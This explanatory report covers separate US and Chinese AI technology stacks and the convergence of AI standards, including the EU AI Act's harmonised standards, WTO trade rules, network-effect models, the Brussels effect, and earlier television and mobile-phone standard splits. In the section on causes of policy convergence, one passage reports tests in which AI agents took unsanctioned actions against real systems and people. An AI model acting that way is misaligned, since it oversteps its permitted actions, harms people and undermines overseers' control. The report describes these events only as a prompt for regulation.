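# Separate National Technology Ecosystems and the Convergence of AI Standards

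## What standards, platforms and technology ecosystems are

A technology ecosystem is the linked set of chips, software, models, services and standards that a country's firms and users depend on. For about two decades, the American and Chinese ecosystems overlapped heavily. They shared internet protocols, and hardware, software and services crossed the border in both directions. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, a Stanford project, traces how mutual suspicion began to weaken those ties. This process is usually called decoupling, a reduction in the trade, investment, technology and research ties between two economies.

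Over the same years, governments began to write rules for artificial intelligence, and many used similar terms, such as risk management, transparency, human oversight and testing. Convergence means that the rules or practices of different jurisdictions become more alike over time. It can happen alongside decoupling, since two countries could run their AI on entirely different chips and still require developers to meet the same safety tests. Two countries could also buy all their chips from the same firm without agreeing on any rules.

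### Standards and laws

A technical standard is an agreed written specification for making or checking a product or process, such as those for paper sizes and plug shapes. Standards are voluntary unless a law requires them, so a firm that ignores a voluntary standard may lose customers but commits no offence. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a public authority can enforce it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard law" only for statutes and government regulations, and classes standards as "soft law", together with certifications, codes of conduct and statements of principle. The paper cites datasets containing more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards from around the world, compared with about 200 state and federal AI laws and regulations in the United States.

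The European Union has both a law and a standard on quality management for AI. Article 17 of its AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems (such as those used in hiring or law enforcement) to run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for how the firm designs, tests, documents and monitors what it sells. The article lists what those procedures must cover but mostly leaves the provider to decide how to do so. The standard, EN 18286, contains requirements and guidance for setting up, running and maintaining such a system, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains. Engineers and auditors can use it as a working document, which they could not do with Article 17.

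The AI Act also gives the standard legal weight, through a process described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission first asks the European standards organisations to write a standard and states which legal requirements it should cover. Their experts write the text while Commission officials observe. The Commission then checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point the document is a harmonised standard with full effect. A provider who follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise.

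According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards organisations adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the reference in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October. In the three months between, a firm could have followed the standard in full without gaining a presumption of conformity. The standard remains optional, and a provider may show by other means that it complies with Article 17.

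The duty itself does not apply yet either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The missing standards were one reason for an amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules. They now start in December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use and in August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate.

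There are still no standards that give a presumption of conformity for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. European Parliament Research notes that the Commission had not requested any by October 2026. The Commission points developers to a code of practice, which is a voluntary aid to compliance and does not give that presumption.

Because the presumption gives official weight to a text written by private organisations, the drafting process has become political. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to be more open about the process (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

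Other legal systems link standards to law differently. China divides its national standards into recommended and mandatory ones, and firms must obey the mandatory ones as they would a regulation. Colorado's AI law, as the state first passed it in 2024, offered a legal defence to firms that found and cured a violation and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. The binding force of a standard (whether it works as guidance, as a legal duty, or as a duty backed by penalties or outside checks) therefore depends on the law around it, and the same text can have different force in different countries.

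### The layers of the AI stack

Engineers call the layers of technology that supply an AI system a stack, because each layer depends on the ones beneath it. The table lists one American and one Chinese supplier for each layer, though in most cases there are several.

| Layer | What it provides | A US supplier | A Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | Rare earths and other minerals for electronics | MP Materials | China Northern Rare Earth |
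| Chipmaking equipment | Machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip | Applied Materials | Naura |
| Chip manufacture | Finished chips | Intel | SMIC |
| AI chip design | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Chip software | Code that lets programs use the processor | Nvidia (CUDA) | Huawei (CANN) |
| Cloud | Computing power for rent | Amazon Web Services | Alibaba Cloud |
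| Development frameworks | Toolkits for building models | Meta (PyTorch, now under an independent foundation) | Baidu (PaddlePaddle) |
| Models | Trained systems | Anthropic (Claude) | DeepSeek |
| Applications | Products for end users | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | ByteDance (Doubao) |

The American and Chinese ecosystems are less self-sufficient than they look. Nvidia designs its processors but relies on TSMC, in Taiwan, to make the most advanced of them. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines used in chipmaking. Many Chinese developers write in PyTorch, which originated at Meta. Each side has a supplier at every layer, so separation is possible, but measuring how far it has gone requires data on who buys and uses what.

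Some of these layers are also platforms, meaning products on which other firms build their own. CUDA, which Nvidia owns, is the clearest example. Programmers have written so much code for it that it works as a standard in practice, although no committee agreed on it. Low-level CUDA code will not run on a Huawei processor until someone rewrites it, and the expense of rewriting it is a switching cost. An adapter, in this case a program that translates the code, can lower that cost. Platforms also tend to benefit from network effects, because each new user gives toolmakers another reason to support the platform.

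### The bodies that write AI standards

The main international committee on AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission created jointly. Its scope is the whole AI ecosystem, from terminology and data to testing and governance, and it first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). Its members are national standards bodies, and its American chair, Wael Diab, said in a presentation that the rule is "one country one vote". The United States runs the secretariat, and a Chinese convener leads one of the working groups.

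The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), based in Geneva, is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its members are governments, but companies and universities can join its technical work. Its standards, called Recommendations, are voluntary unless a country writes them into its law.

In Europe, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 is responsible for AI standards. Two European standards organisations, CEN (general) and CENELEC (electrotechnical), set up the committee in June 2021. According to iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, its remit is to consider adopting international standards, including those of SC 42, and to support EU legislation. In August 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced that the committee had strengthened its engagement with Chinese counterparts at an AI conference in Shanghai.

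The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) oversees China's national standards and represents the country in ISO and IEC. Its technical committee TC260 writes cybersecurity standards and much of China's technical guidance on AI safety. TC260 works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, so its drafts often accompany binding rules.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, publishes measurement methods and voluntary guidance. It is not a regulator, and a private body called ANSI holds the American seat at ISO. The government recently renamed NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as CAISSI, in line with President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" (SI) over "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super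 Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in government for testing commercial systems. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from early November, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Later that month, however, the centre released a draft for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

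Firms rely on these bodies in different ways. White reported in *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* that, at a 2026 summit on AI standards, some European organisations argued that they could not comply with the AI Act without the standards they had been promised. American organisations were using NIST's voluntary documents to navigate differing state laws in the absence of a general federal law.

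### The trade rule that favours international standards

A country could shut out foreign goods without a tariff by writing its own specification for every product, so World Trade Organization (WTO) members accept limits on how they write such rules. The limits go back to a Standards Code that 32 parties signed at the end of the Tokyo Round of trade talks in 1979, according to UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*. Its successor came into force with the WTO on 1 January 1995. It aims to keep regulations, standards, testing and certification from creating "unnecessary obstacles to trade", according to the WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014).

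The central provision is Article 2.4 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. Where a government needs a technical regulation (the agreement's term for a mandatory product rule) and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, the government must use that standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for the regulation. It may depart from the standard if following it would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective. The article lists climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as possible reasons. Legitimate objectives under the agreement include protecting national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting health, safety and the environment. A parallel duty applies to testing and certification procedures.

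Peru used this duty to win a case against the European Communities in 2002. The Communities had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard let sellers use it, with a qualifier, for others. The duty is weaker for AI than that case might suggest. National security is a permitted objective, and governments readily invoke it for advanced chips and models. The agreement covers goods but not services, so it plainly applies to a robot or a medical scanner but may not apply to a model that customers reach over the internet. The WTO's Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, after the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing against it.

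The quality management standard shows how the exception might work. An international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023, but Europe still developed its own, finishing it in 2026. The European Commission prefers international standards where they fit, but held that this one's goals and definitions did not match the AI Act's requirements. An argument that a standard is "inappropriate" would use similar reasoning, though it might fail if challenged.

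### One product in two markets

People often call two countries' rules "aligned", which can mean any of four things. Suppose a company makes a hospital monitor with an AI model that warns nurses of sepsis, and sells it in countries A and B.

If both countries have identical rules, for example that the monitor must catch 90 of every 100 cases in the same kind of test, the company can design the monitor once. It may still have to pay for the test twice, because each country may accept results only from its own laboratories.

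Compatibility is a product's ability to work with the systems around it. The monitor is compatible with hospitals in both countries if it can exchange data with their record systems, either because those systems share a format or because the company supplies an adapter. It can be compatible even in a country where it is illegal to sell. Faveri and colleagues call this kind of compatibility technical interoperability and distinguish it from regulatory interoperability, which is deliberate overlap between rules.

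Under mutual recognition, country B accepts A's tests or certificates as proof that a product meets B's requirements, and A does the same for B, so the company tests only once. The two countries' rules can differ, because a laboratory in A can check the monitor against B's threshold of 80 cases and B will accept the result. An agreement of this type between the EU and the United States has covered telecommunications equipment since the late 1990s. Countries can go further and accept the other country's rule itself as good enough, and Article 2.7 of the WTO agreement requires members to give that positive consideration.

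Convergence is a change over time, so observing it requires comparing at least two dates. If A required 90 cases in 2022, when B had no rule, and B introduced a threshold of 80 in 2026, the two have converged without becoming identical. If B's threshold is only advice, they have converged in wording but much less in binding force. The company might also build every monitor to A's stricter rule because one production line is cheaper than two. Practice in B would then move towards A's without any change in B's law, which is one form of what scholars call the Brussels effect.

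### Why both questions matter for safety

Some AI models are harder to contain than a physical device such as a patient monitor. A dangerous monitor harms patients where it is installed, and customs officers can stop it at the border. But when a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, users in every country can run it and remove its safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copies. A model that stays on its developer's servers can still help a user in one country break into computers in another. The people at risk may live where the developer has no office and where none of the rules on its testing apply.

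Which controls a government has depends on how the ecosystems are structured. A state whose firms supply chips or cloud services can withhold them or set conditions on their use. It loses this control over developers who have moved to their own stack, and its testers may also lose access to those developers' models. There is also a safety argument for separation, since a flaw in a component that everybody uses affects all of them at once.

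If standards converge so that two countries test for the same dangerous capability by the same method, each can interpret the other's results even if they share no suppliers, and a developer gains less by moving to the laxer country. But a common standard is only as good as the test used to apply it. At the summit White covered, OECD economist Luis Aranda said that standards describe what good looks like, "but they don't tell you how to measure good." A poor test adopted by every country would pass the same unsafe model everywhere.

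## Theories of why standards split or merge

Users gain from sharing a standard, but switching to a shared one costs money and can mean giving up something better suited to local needs. Economists have modelled this trade-off since the mid-1980s, and their models explain a good deal about chips and software but less about governments, which may want a separate standard even when their citizens would be better off without one. Political scientists have other theories about why governments want this, and about why laws in different countries become similar.

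### Network effects and switching costs

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied products that become more useful to each buyer as more people use them. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as with computers, where more owners attract more software. In their model, firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility with rivals, while those with small networks tend to favour it. By the same reasoning, the country with the larger ecosystem has less reason to pay for an adapter that makes the two ecosystems compatible.

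Suppose a standard is worth 0.1 points to each user for every million people who use it. Country A has 60 million users and country B has 100 million, and each country has its own standard. A's standard suits its users better, perhaps because it handles their language well, and this is worth 5 extra points to each of them. Switching to B's standard subtracts 3 points for each user.

| What a user in A does | Value of the network | Better fit | Switching cost | Total |
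|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays, along with everyone else in A | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Moves to B's standard alone | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Moves together with everyone else in A | 16 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Stays, with an adapter that delivers 80 per cent of the benefit of B's users | 14 | 5 | 0 | 19 |

Everyone in A would gain 2 points if they all switched to B's standard, but a user who switches alone drops from 11 points to 7, so nobody goes first. That changes only if about 20 million people switch. At that point either standard is worth 9 points to a user in A, and each further switch makes B's more attractive, so the rest follow quickly, a process economists call tipping.

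Farrell and Saloner (1986) showed in *Installed Base and Compatibility* why gradual transitions are difficult. Early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary incompatibility, which can produce "excess inertia". Newcomers may also do the opposite and rush to a new standard without considering the harm to users who stay on the old one. The last user in A to stay would have a standard worth barely 5 points. Farrell and Saloner also found that a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently, which suggests that a short, well-timed subsidy might do the same for a national standard.

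A government can keep A separate on purpose. A subsidy of more than 2 points for each user who stays raises the value of staying above 13. A ban has the same result if the penalty for breaking it exceeds 2 points per user. Either policy also deprives each of B's 100 million users of the 6 points they would have gained from A's arrival.

An adapter changes the calculation much more than a subsidy does. If an adapter gives A 80 per cent of the benefit of B's users, keeping its own standard is worth 19 points and A has no reason to switch. Even an adapter that delivered a little over 20 per cent would make staying the better choice. If the adapter works in both directions, B's users get 14.8 points instead of the 16 they would get from a merger. Separate standards can therefore last for a long time with little loss to anyone.

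All of this depends on each additional million users being worth 0.1 points. If they were worth less than 0.08, A's users would do better to stay even if they could all move together. The value of additional users probably differs a lot between layers of the AI stack. Programmers benefit when many others write for the same chip software, because they can reuse that code. A person asking a chatbot for a recipe gains little from the chatbot's popularity in another country. Two doctoral students argue in an article for the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, that language models work at the application layer and do not need the universal compatibility that operating systems and networks do. They suggest there may be no AI equivalent of "Wintel", the pairing of Windows software and Intel chips that dominated personal computers. That could change if AI agents from different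 firms have to exchange messages and payments.

### Lock-in and its critics

Paul David's 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard described how an early choice can outlast the reasons for it. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, which gave offices a reason to keep buying QWERTY machines. Building machines for the existing typists was easier than retraining them.

W. Brian Arthur's 1989 mathematical model has two technologies and two kinds of adopter, who arrive in random order and prefer different technologies. Each adoption makes a technology more valuable to later adopters. At first people choose the technology they prefer, but eventually one gains, by chance, a lead large enough to outweigh the other group's preference, and everyone chooses it from then on. Comparing the quality of the two technologies is therefore not enough to predict which one will win.

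If Arthur is right, the timing of a policy can matter as much as its size. A two-year ban on foreign chips might lead developers to adopt a domestic chip's software, and they might keep using it after the ban ended because their code now ran on it.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis thought their colleagues had exaggerated the problem. They argued that many network effects are "resolvable by the familiar mechanisms of ownership and contract". In the example above, suppose a company owns B's standard and pays each of the first 20 million users who switch from A enough to cover their temporary loss. The payments would total 40 million points, while B's existing users would gain 600 million once all of A's users had joined. The owner would profit if it could charge B's existing users for even a tenth of that gain. Nvidia could try this with CUDA. It is harder for an open standard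 with no owner, and a foreign government can forbid the deal.

Discussion is another remedy for coordination failure. A survey by Farrell and Klemperer distinguishes several kinds of failure, including "splintering", when users scatter across standards, and "wait-and-see", when everybody delays. It also covers consensus standards, which committees reach by discussion. If all of A's users prefer 13 points to 11, they may only need to meet and agree on a date to switch. When participants want different outcomes, discussion alone is less likely to settle the matter, and standards committees become places for bargaining.

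### Why a government may want separation

The economic models mostly treat separation as an accident or a matter of taste. Governments often choose it deliberately, for at least four reasons.

One explanation is security. After DeepSeek released its model in early 2025, the University System of Georgia banned it, along with TikTok and WeChat, citing data security and cybersecurity risks, according to the Internet Governance Project. Officials can impose such a ban because they fear what a foreign supplier could do with the data or the software, even without proof that the product has done harm.

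Industrial policy is another reason for separate standards. A government may accept a loss to users now so that domestic suppliers can earn revenue and learn from their customers. This works only if those suppliers eventually catch up; otherwise, users are left with the worse product. The article also questions a common reason for wanting to lead in AI, the belief that the leading country will dominate the world economy. It draws on Jeffrey Ding's research, which ties growth more to how widely businesses use a technology than to who invented it.

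Governments also want control over information. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". Such a rule favors domestic models but does not by itself require domestic chips, since a developer can filter answers on any processor.

The fourth reason is fear of being cut off. In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell (not the Farrell of the economic papers) and Abraham Newman called the underlying problem "weaponized interdependence". Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, partly because of the network effects described above. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") or to deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). Their cases include SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. American leaders see the chip supply chain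 similarly, and US export controls on advanced chips are the main example in AI.

The risk of a cut-off can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose A's users could all move to B's standard, but would be left with nothing if they lost access. If they think the chance of a cut-off is more than one in eight, they would do better to stay on their own standard, which guarantees them 11 points. An adapter is less risky, because a user who loses it still has those 11 points. This may be why governments that build their own stacks still let firms use software that connects to foreign ones.

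A threat to cut off supply also gives its target a reason to find substitutes, so a state that uses a chokepoint may weaken it. How quickly this happens depends on how hard the component is to replace.

### Five causes of policy convergence

The convergence of laws needs a separate explanation. In 2005, Katharina Holzinger and Christoph Knill classified the causes of convergence into five groups, and *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) builds on their work.

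Imposition means that a stronger party makes something conditional on adopting a policy, as the EU does when it requires countries that want to join to adopt its laws. Harmonisation means that governments accept a common legal obligation, usually through a treaty or a regional body, and change their laws to meet it. Regulatory competition is pressure from trade and investment. A government may relax a rule because it fears that firms will leave, but a large market with strict product rules can also lead its trading partners to tighten theirs.

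Communication covers learning from other countries, copying them, and taking advice from international organisations, all without any obligation. Finally, governments may respond independently to the same problem. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes events that could prompt such responses. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real systems and people during tests. The institute had recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. If several governments now require developers to isolate their tests, each may be responding to these events rather than copying the others.

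The cause of convergence affects how much it changes what firms must do and how long it lasts. Countries can easily copy each other's vocabulary, so communication can produce similar documents that impose different duties, a pattern that Faveri and Bhasin call divergence within convergence. A treaty obligation is more likely to change what firms must do, provided that somebody enforces it. An imposed rule may last only as long as the pressure behind it.

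### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules abroad without an international agreement. The effect is de facto when firms choose to apply the rules outside the EU, and de jure when other governments write similar laws. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, distinguishes this effect from extraterritorial application, in which EU law itself binds a foreign company. For example, an American developer that follows the AI Act for its European customers is obeying the law, and the de facto effect occurs only if it also follows the Act for customers in Texas.

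Bradford argues that a de facto effect requires a jurisdiction with a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. The rules must also apply to a target that cannot easily escape them, and firms must be unable to vary the relevant products or practices cheaply by market. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied a version of these conditions to the proposed AI Act. They concluded that both de facto and de jure effects were likely for parts of the law. They thought a de facto effect was especially likely for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal technology, and less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, whose markets are more regional.

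The EU meets the first condition, with about 450 million consumers, but its capacity to enforce is less certain. Duties on providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By October, critics in Europe were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Even so, few other places have comparable powers. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, and found bodies with a mandate to evaluate AI in eleven of them. Only the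 EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

On strictness, Siegmann and Anderljung's most confident predictions, including those for medical devices and worker management systems, remain untested because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

A firm cannot avoid the AI Act's duties by moving its headquarters, because they apply to firms with European customers wherever those firms are based. It can still keep a product out of Europe or release it there later. However, Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover models that developers keep in-house and never release publicly.

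The evidence for a de jure effect is weaker. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators of the AI Act. Peru had passed laws that echo it, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* had also predicted a limited Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* argues that the AI Act's influence abroad is better described as governments learning from each other's experiments and revising their rules as they go.

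Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways a de jure effect could happen, and most of them match Holzinger and Knill's categories, so it is not really a sixth cause of convergence. Foreign governments may admire the EU's rules and copy them, the EU may promote them in international bodies, or it may attach them to trade terms. The fourth route starts with the de facto effect. Once a country's exporters comply with EU rules, a similar law at home adds little to their costs.

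### Can developers vary compliance by market?

Writers about AI disagree most about Bradford's last condition, that firms cannot cheaply treat each market differently. Schwab and colleagues set out both sides in their literature review.

Joel Christoph argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is easier to divide between markets than data protection was. To meet the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, firms rebuilt the systems that process data, manage consent and store records, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker systems running elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures, which is cheap because the developer has already paid for the model, the expensive part.

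M. V. Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, had argued instead that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models becomes the worldwide baseline for the most capable models of the companies that sign it. Iradukunda reasoned that the Code's safety measures act on the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Christoph made an exception for frontier models, where safety requirements may eventually force changes to the model. Christoph thought the EU could influence practice there if it specified those requirements early enough. The remaining dispute is whether the Code already forces such changes, and the answer varies by duty.

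Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the best example for Iradukunda's side, because a developer who wanted an unfiltered version for other markets would have to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this kind of problem "early forking". Security is also hard to vary by market, since a thief who copies a model's parameters from a server in Virginia has the same model that Europeans use. But a developer can filter a chatbot's answers in some countries and not others, and can send a detailed report to Brussels and a short one elsewhere.

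According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), appropriate safety measures under the Code "can include" filtering and cleaning the training data. That wording leaves developers some freedom to choose measures they can vary by market, so Iradukunda's conclusion is too strong as a general claim. Developers may still use the same measures everywhere, because a second version needs its own testing and maintenance, and they have little to gain from removing a safeguard if few paying customers object to it. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen, for example, probably loses very few sales in any country.

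Compliance paperwork might also spread beyond the EU if the EU made it convenient enough. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) described a compliance team choosing between a package for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere could also use. Christoph proposed a common template for evaluation results that would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, and which methods and hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide whether the results met its own threshold without repeating the test. Without a common template, the team might end up preparing five different packages. Christoph also warned that firms' interim compliance systems can become entrenched and costly to unify later, which is the lock-in that economists describe.

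### What to look for

Each theory implies something that researchers could observe, and something that would count against it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects | Small standards last where a larger network adds little or adapters work well; elsewhere users switch in a rush | Users leave a small standard at a steady pace, whatever others do |
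| Lock-in | Users stay on a standard after the subsidy or ban that favoured it has ended | Users return to the old supplier soon afterwards |
| Weaponized interdependence | States first replace the components that a rival could cut off, even at a higher price | Spending on substitutes follows price and ignores exposure |
| Imposition | A country adopts a rule when an outside party attaches a condition, and may weaken it when the condition ends | The country had already planned the rule |
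| Harmonisation | Members of an agreement grow more alike after it takes effect than non-members do | Members and non-members change at the same rate |
| Regulatory competition | A country changes its rules after a trade rival does | Rules change equally in countries that do not compete |
| Communication | Similar wording appears after officials meet or an international body publishes a model text | The similar texts came before any contact |
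| Independent responses | Similar duties, often in different words, follow the same kind of incident | Countries without the problem adopt the same rules |
| De facto Brussels effect | Developers change their products worldwide after an EU duty begins, mainly where separate versions are expensive | Developers keep a weaker version for other markets |
| De jure Brussels effect | New laws elsewhere reuse the EU's categories and duties | New laws follow another model, or predate the EU's |

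Companies around the world might adopt identical practices because they apply EU rules everywhere, known as the de facto Brussels effect, or because they respond independently to local customers, courts or accidents. A single comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, but the EU's delay of its high-risk rules, many of which were due to apply in August 2026, might make it possible to do so. If companies outside the EU were preparing to follow the rules worldwide because of EU law, that work should have slowed when the date moved, whereas the delay should have made little difference to companies responding to local pressures.

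## Earlier divided standards, from colour television to mobile phones

Countries split over technical standards long before AI, and some of those splits are now over. France promoted its own colour television system in the 1960s, Japan built its own mobile phone system in the 1990s, and China tried to introduce national standards for wireless security and third-generation phones in the 2000s. Governments agreed on a single standard for 5G but then refused to buy each other's equipment.

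### Colour television

In 1950 the United States broadcasting regulator adopted a colour television standard from the network CBS, but the six million black-and-white sets then in use could not show CBS's colour programmes. Few people bought new sets, and in December 1953 the regulator adopted the NTSC standard, which worked with the old ones. Elliott's *High Definition TV* recounts this episode as background to a later dispute over high-definition television.

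Many European engineers expected to adopt NTSC too. But the French inventor Henri de France patented an alternative, SECAM, in 1956, and Walter Bruch of the German firm Telefunken presented a third system, PAL, in 1962. A television built for one system showed colour programmes broadcast in another only in black and white, if at all.

The French government had commercial reasons for backing SECAM. Gaillard (2007), in *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France*, quotes a 1965 note by an adviser to the French information minister. The adviser warned that Germany could make sets for 25 to 30 per cent less, and that if both countries used the same system, French firms would have to compete without tariffs or quotas to protect them. France had already used a television standard to protect its manufacturers. In the 1950s the head of French broadcasting described the country's unusual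 819-line black-and-white standard as a "technical bolt" more effective than a customs duty.

France also feared depending on the United States. In 1964 General Electric bought 49 per cent of Bull, the main French computer maker, whose machines France needed for its nuclear weapons programme. Elliott describes SECAM as part of the response, since it gave France an electronics industry built on a French patent.

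France then looked for allies. Time's *Europe* reported that France's information minister had gone to Moscow with a team of technicians, soon after France made trade concessions to the Soviet bloc. France and the Soviet Union announced a deal on SECAM in March 1965, two days before the international radio committee, the CCIR, met in Vienna to recommend a common system. The adviser hoped that the Soviet choice would bring in East Germany and West Germany would follow. East Germany adopted SECAM, but West Germany kept PAL.

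By Gaillard's count, 22 delegations in Vienna voted for SECAM, 12 for PAL and 6 for NTSC. Elliott's figures differ slightly. The result changed little, because the committee could only make recommendations and most of the richer markets were on the losing side. When the committee met again in Oslo in 1966, the chairman asked whether delegates had authority to change their votes. The West German spokesman said he would need the agreement of at least six bodies at home, which would take a year or more. The British delegation had no authority to change its vote.

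SECAM did protect French manufacturers. Imports supplied only 6 per cent of the colour sets sold in France in 1970 and 19 per cent in 1976. The patents earned about 500 million francs on research that had cost 100 million, partly because PAL used some of them. But SECAM failed as an export strategy. The Soviet bloc made its own sets and paid no licence fees, and in 1982 France accounted for 2.1 per cent of television exports from nine Western European countries. French viewers paid for the protection through higher prices. In 1967, when nearly all sets were still black and white, a set cost on average 80 per cent more in France than in West Germany. Gaillard attributes part of that gap to the 819-line standard and part to other weaknesses in the French industry.

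West German firms could sell PAL sets across most of Western Europe, but many of them did not survive. Telefunken restricted its patent licences to keep Japanese rivals out, so Japanese firms opened factories in England. The patents expired in 1982, and foreign competitors bought the German makers one by one. France still had a national television industry in the mid-1980s. Its separate standard, SECAM, probably helped, though France also had fewer competing manufacturers.

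By 1975, integrated circuits had reduced costs enough for the French subsidiary of Philips to make sets that received both PAL and SECAM. East Germans bought PAL decoders to watch Western channels in colour, and East German factories later built sets with both decoders, according to The Great Bear (2014), a British firm that restores old recordings. Broadcasters still had to convert foreign programmes, which required expensive equipment and reduced picture quality.

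Cheap adapters kept the split tolerable, but they also made it easier for countries to leave the less widely used standard. According to a history of SECAM hosted by Retro CDN, many Eastern European countries switched to PAL after communism fell, when sets that handled several standards were already common. ITU's *Conventional Television Systems* (1998) still included all three systems. Digital broadcasting later replaced them with a new set of regional standards.

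### GSM and its rivals

In the early 1980s, a mobile phone from one European country often did not work in another. European telecommunications administrations began work on a common digital system in 1982. In 1987, operators from thirteen countries committed to the system, called GSM, and a European directive reserved radio spectrum for it. The first commercial GSM network opened in Finland in 1991.

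The American regulator let mobile operators choose their own digital standards, and they built several incompatible networks. Customers who changed operator often needed a new phone. Japan's operators used a standard called PDC, which grew out of work at the national telephone company, NTT, and began service in 1993. No other country adopted it widely.

GSM had a billion subscribers by 2004 and two billion by 2006. InformationWeek credits it with helping to turn Ericsson and Nokia into global companies. In 2000 the United States had about 39 mobile subscriptions per 100 people, while Italy and Finland had more than 70. The divided standards explain only part of that gap, since Americans also paid to receive mobile calls and had cheap local landline calls.

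One large benefit of the American approach was that it gave Qualcomm, a Californian company, a market in which to prove CDMA. This technique lets many phones share the same frequencies by giving each signal its own code. All three main standards for third-generation (3G) phones used it, including the one Europe chose. If every country had required GSM in 1990, engineers might have waited much longer to learn how well CDMA worked at scale.

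Japan's separate system hurt the country mainly through lost exports. PDC had tens of millions of users at home, enough to support several manufacturers, and by 1999 these companies were making phones that could send email and open web pages. But they designed the phones to the specifications of Japanese operators. To sell abroad, they had to develop separate GSM models and compete with Nokia, which could spread its costs over far more phones. Sony merged its handset business with Ericsson's in 2001, and NEC and Panasonic largely gave up on foreign markets a few years later. Japanese commentators compared the industry to the animals of the Galápagos, which evolved in isolation.

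Incompatibility cannot fully explain why Japanese phone manufacturers struggled abroad. In October 2001 Japan became the first country to launch W-CDMA, the 3G standard that Europe also adopted, but its manufacturers still failed to recover in foreign markets. They had spent years building phones to order for a few domestic operators, and changing the radio standard did not give them foreign customers or low-cost designs.

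### WAPI

The encryption in early Wi-Fi equipment was easy to break, so in 2001 China's information industry ministry set up a group of domestic companies and research institutes to write an alternative security standard, called WAPI.

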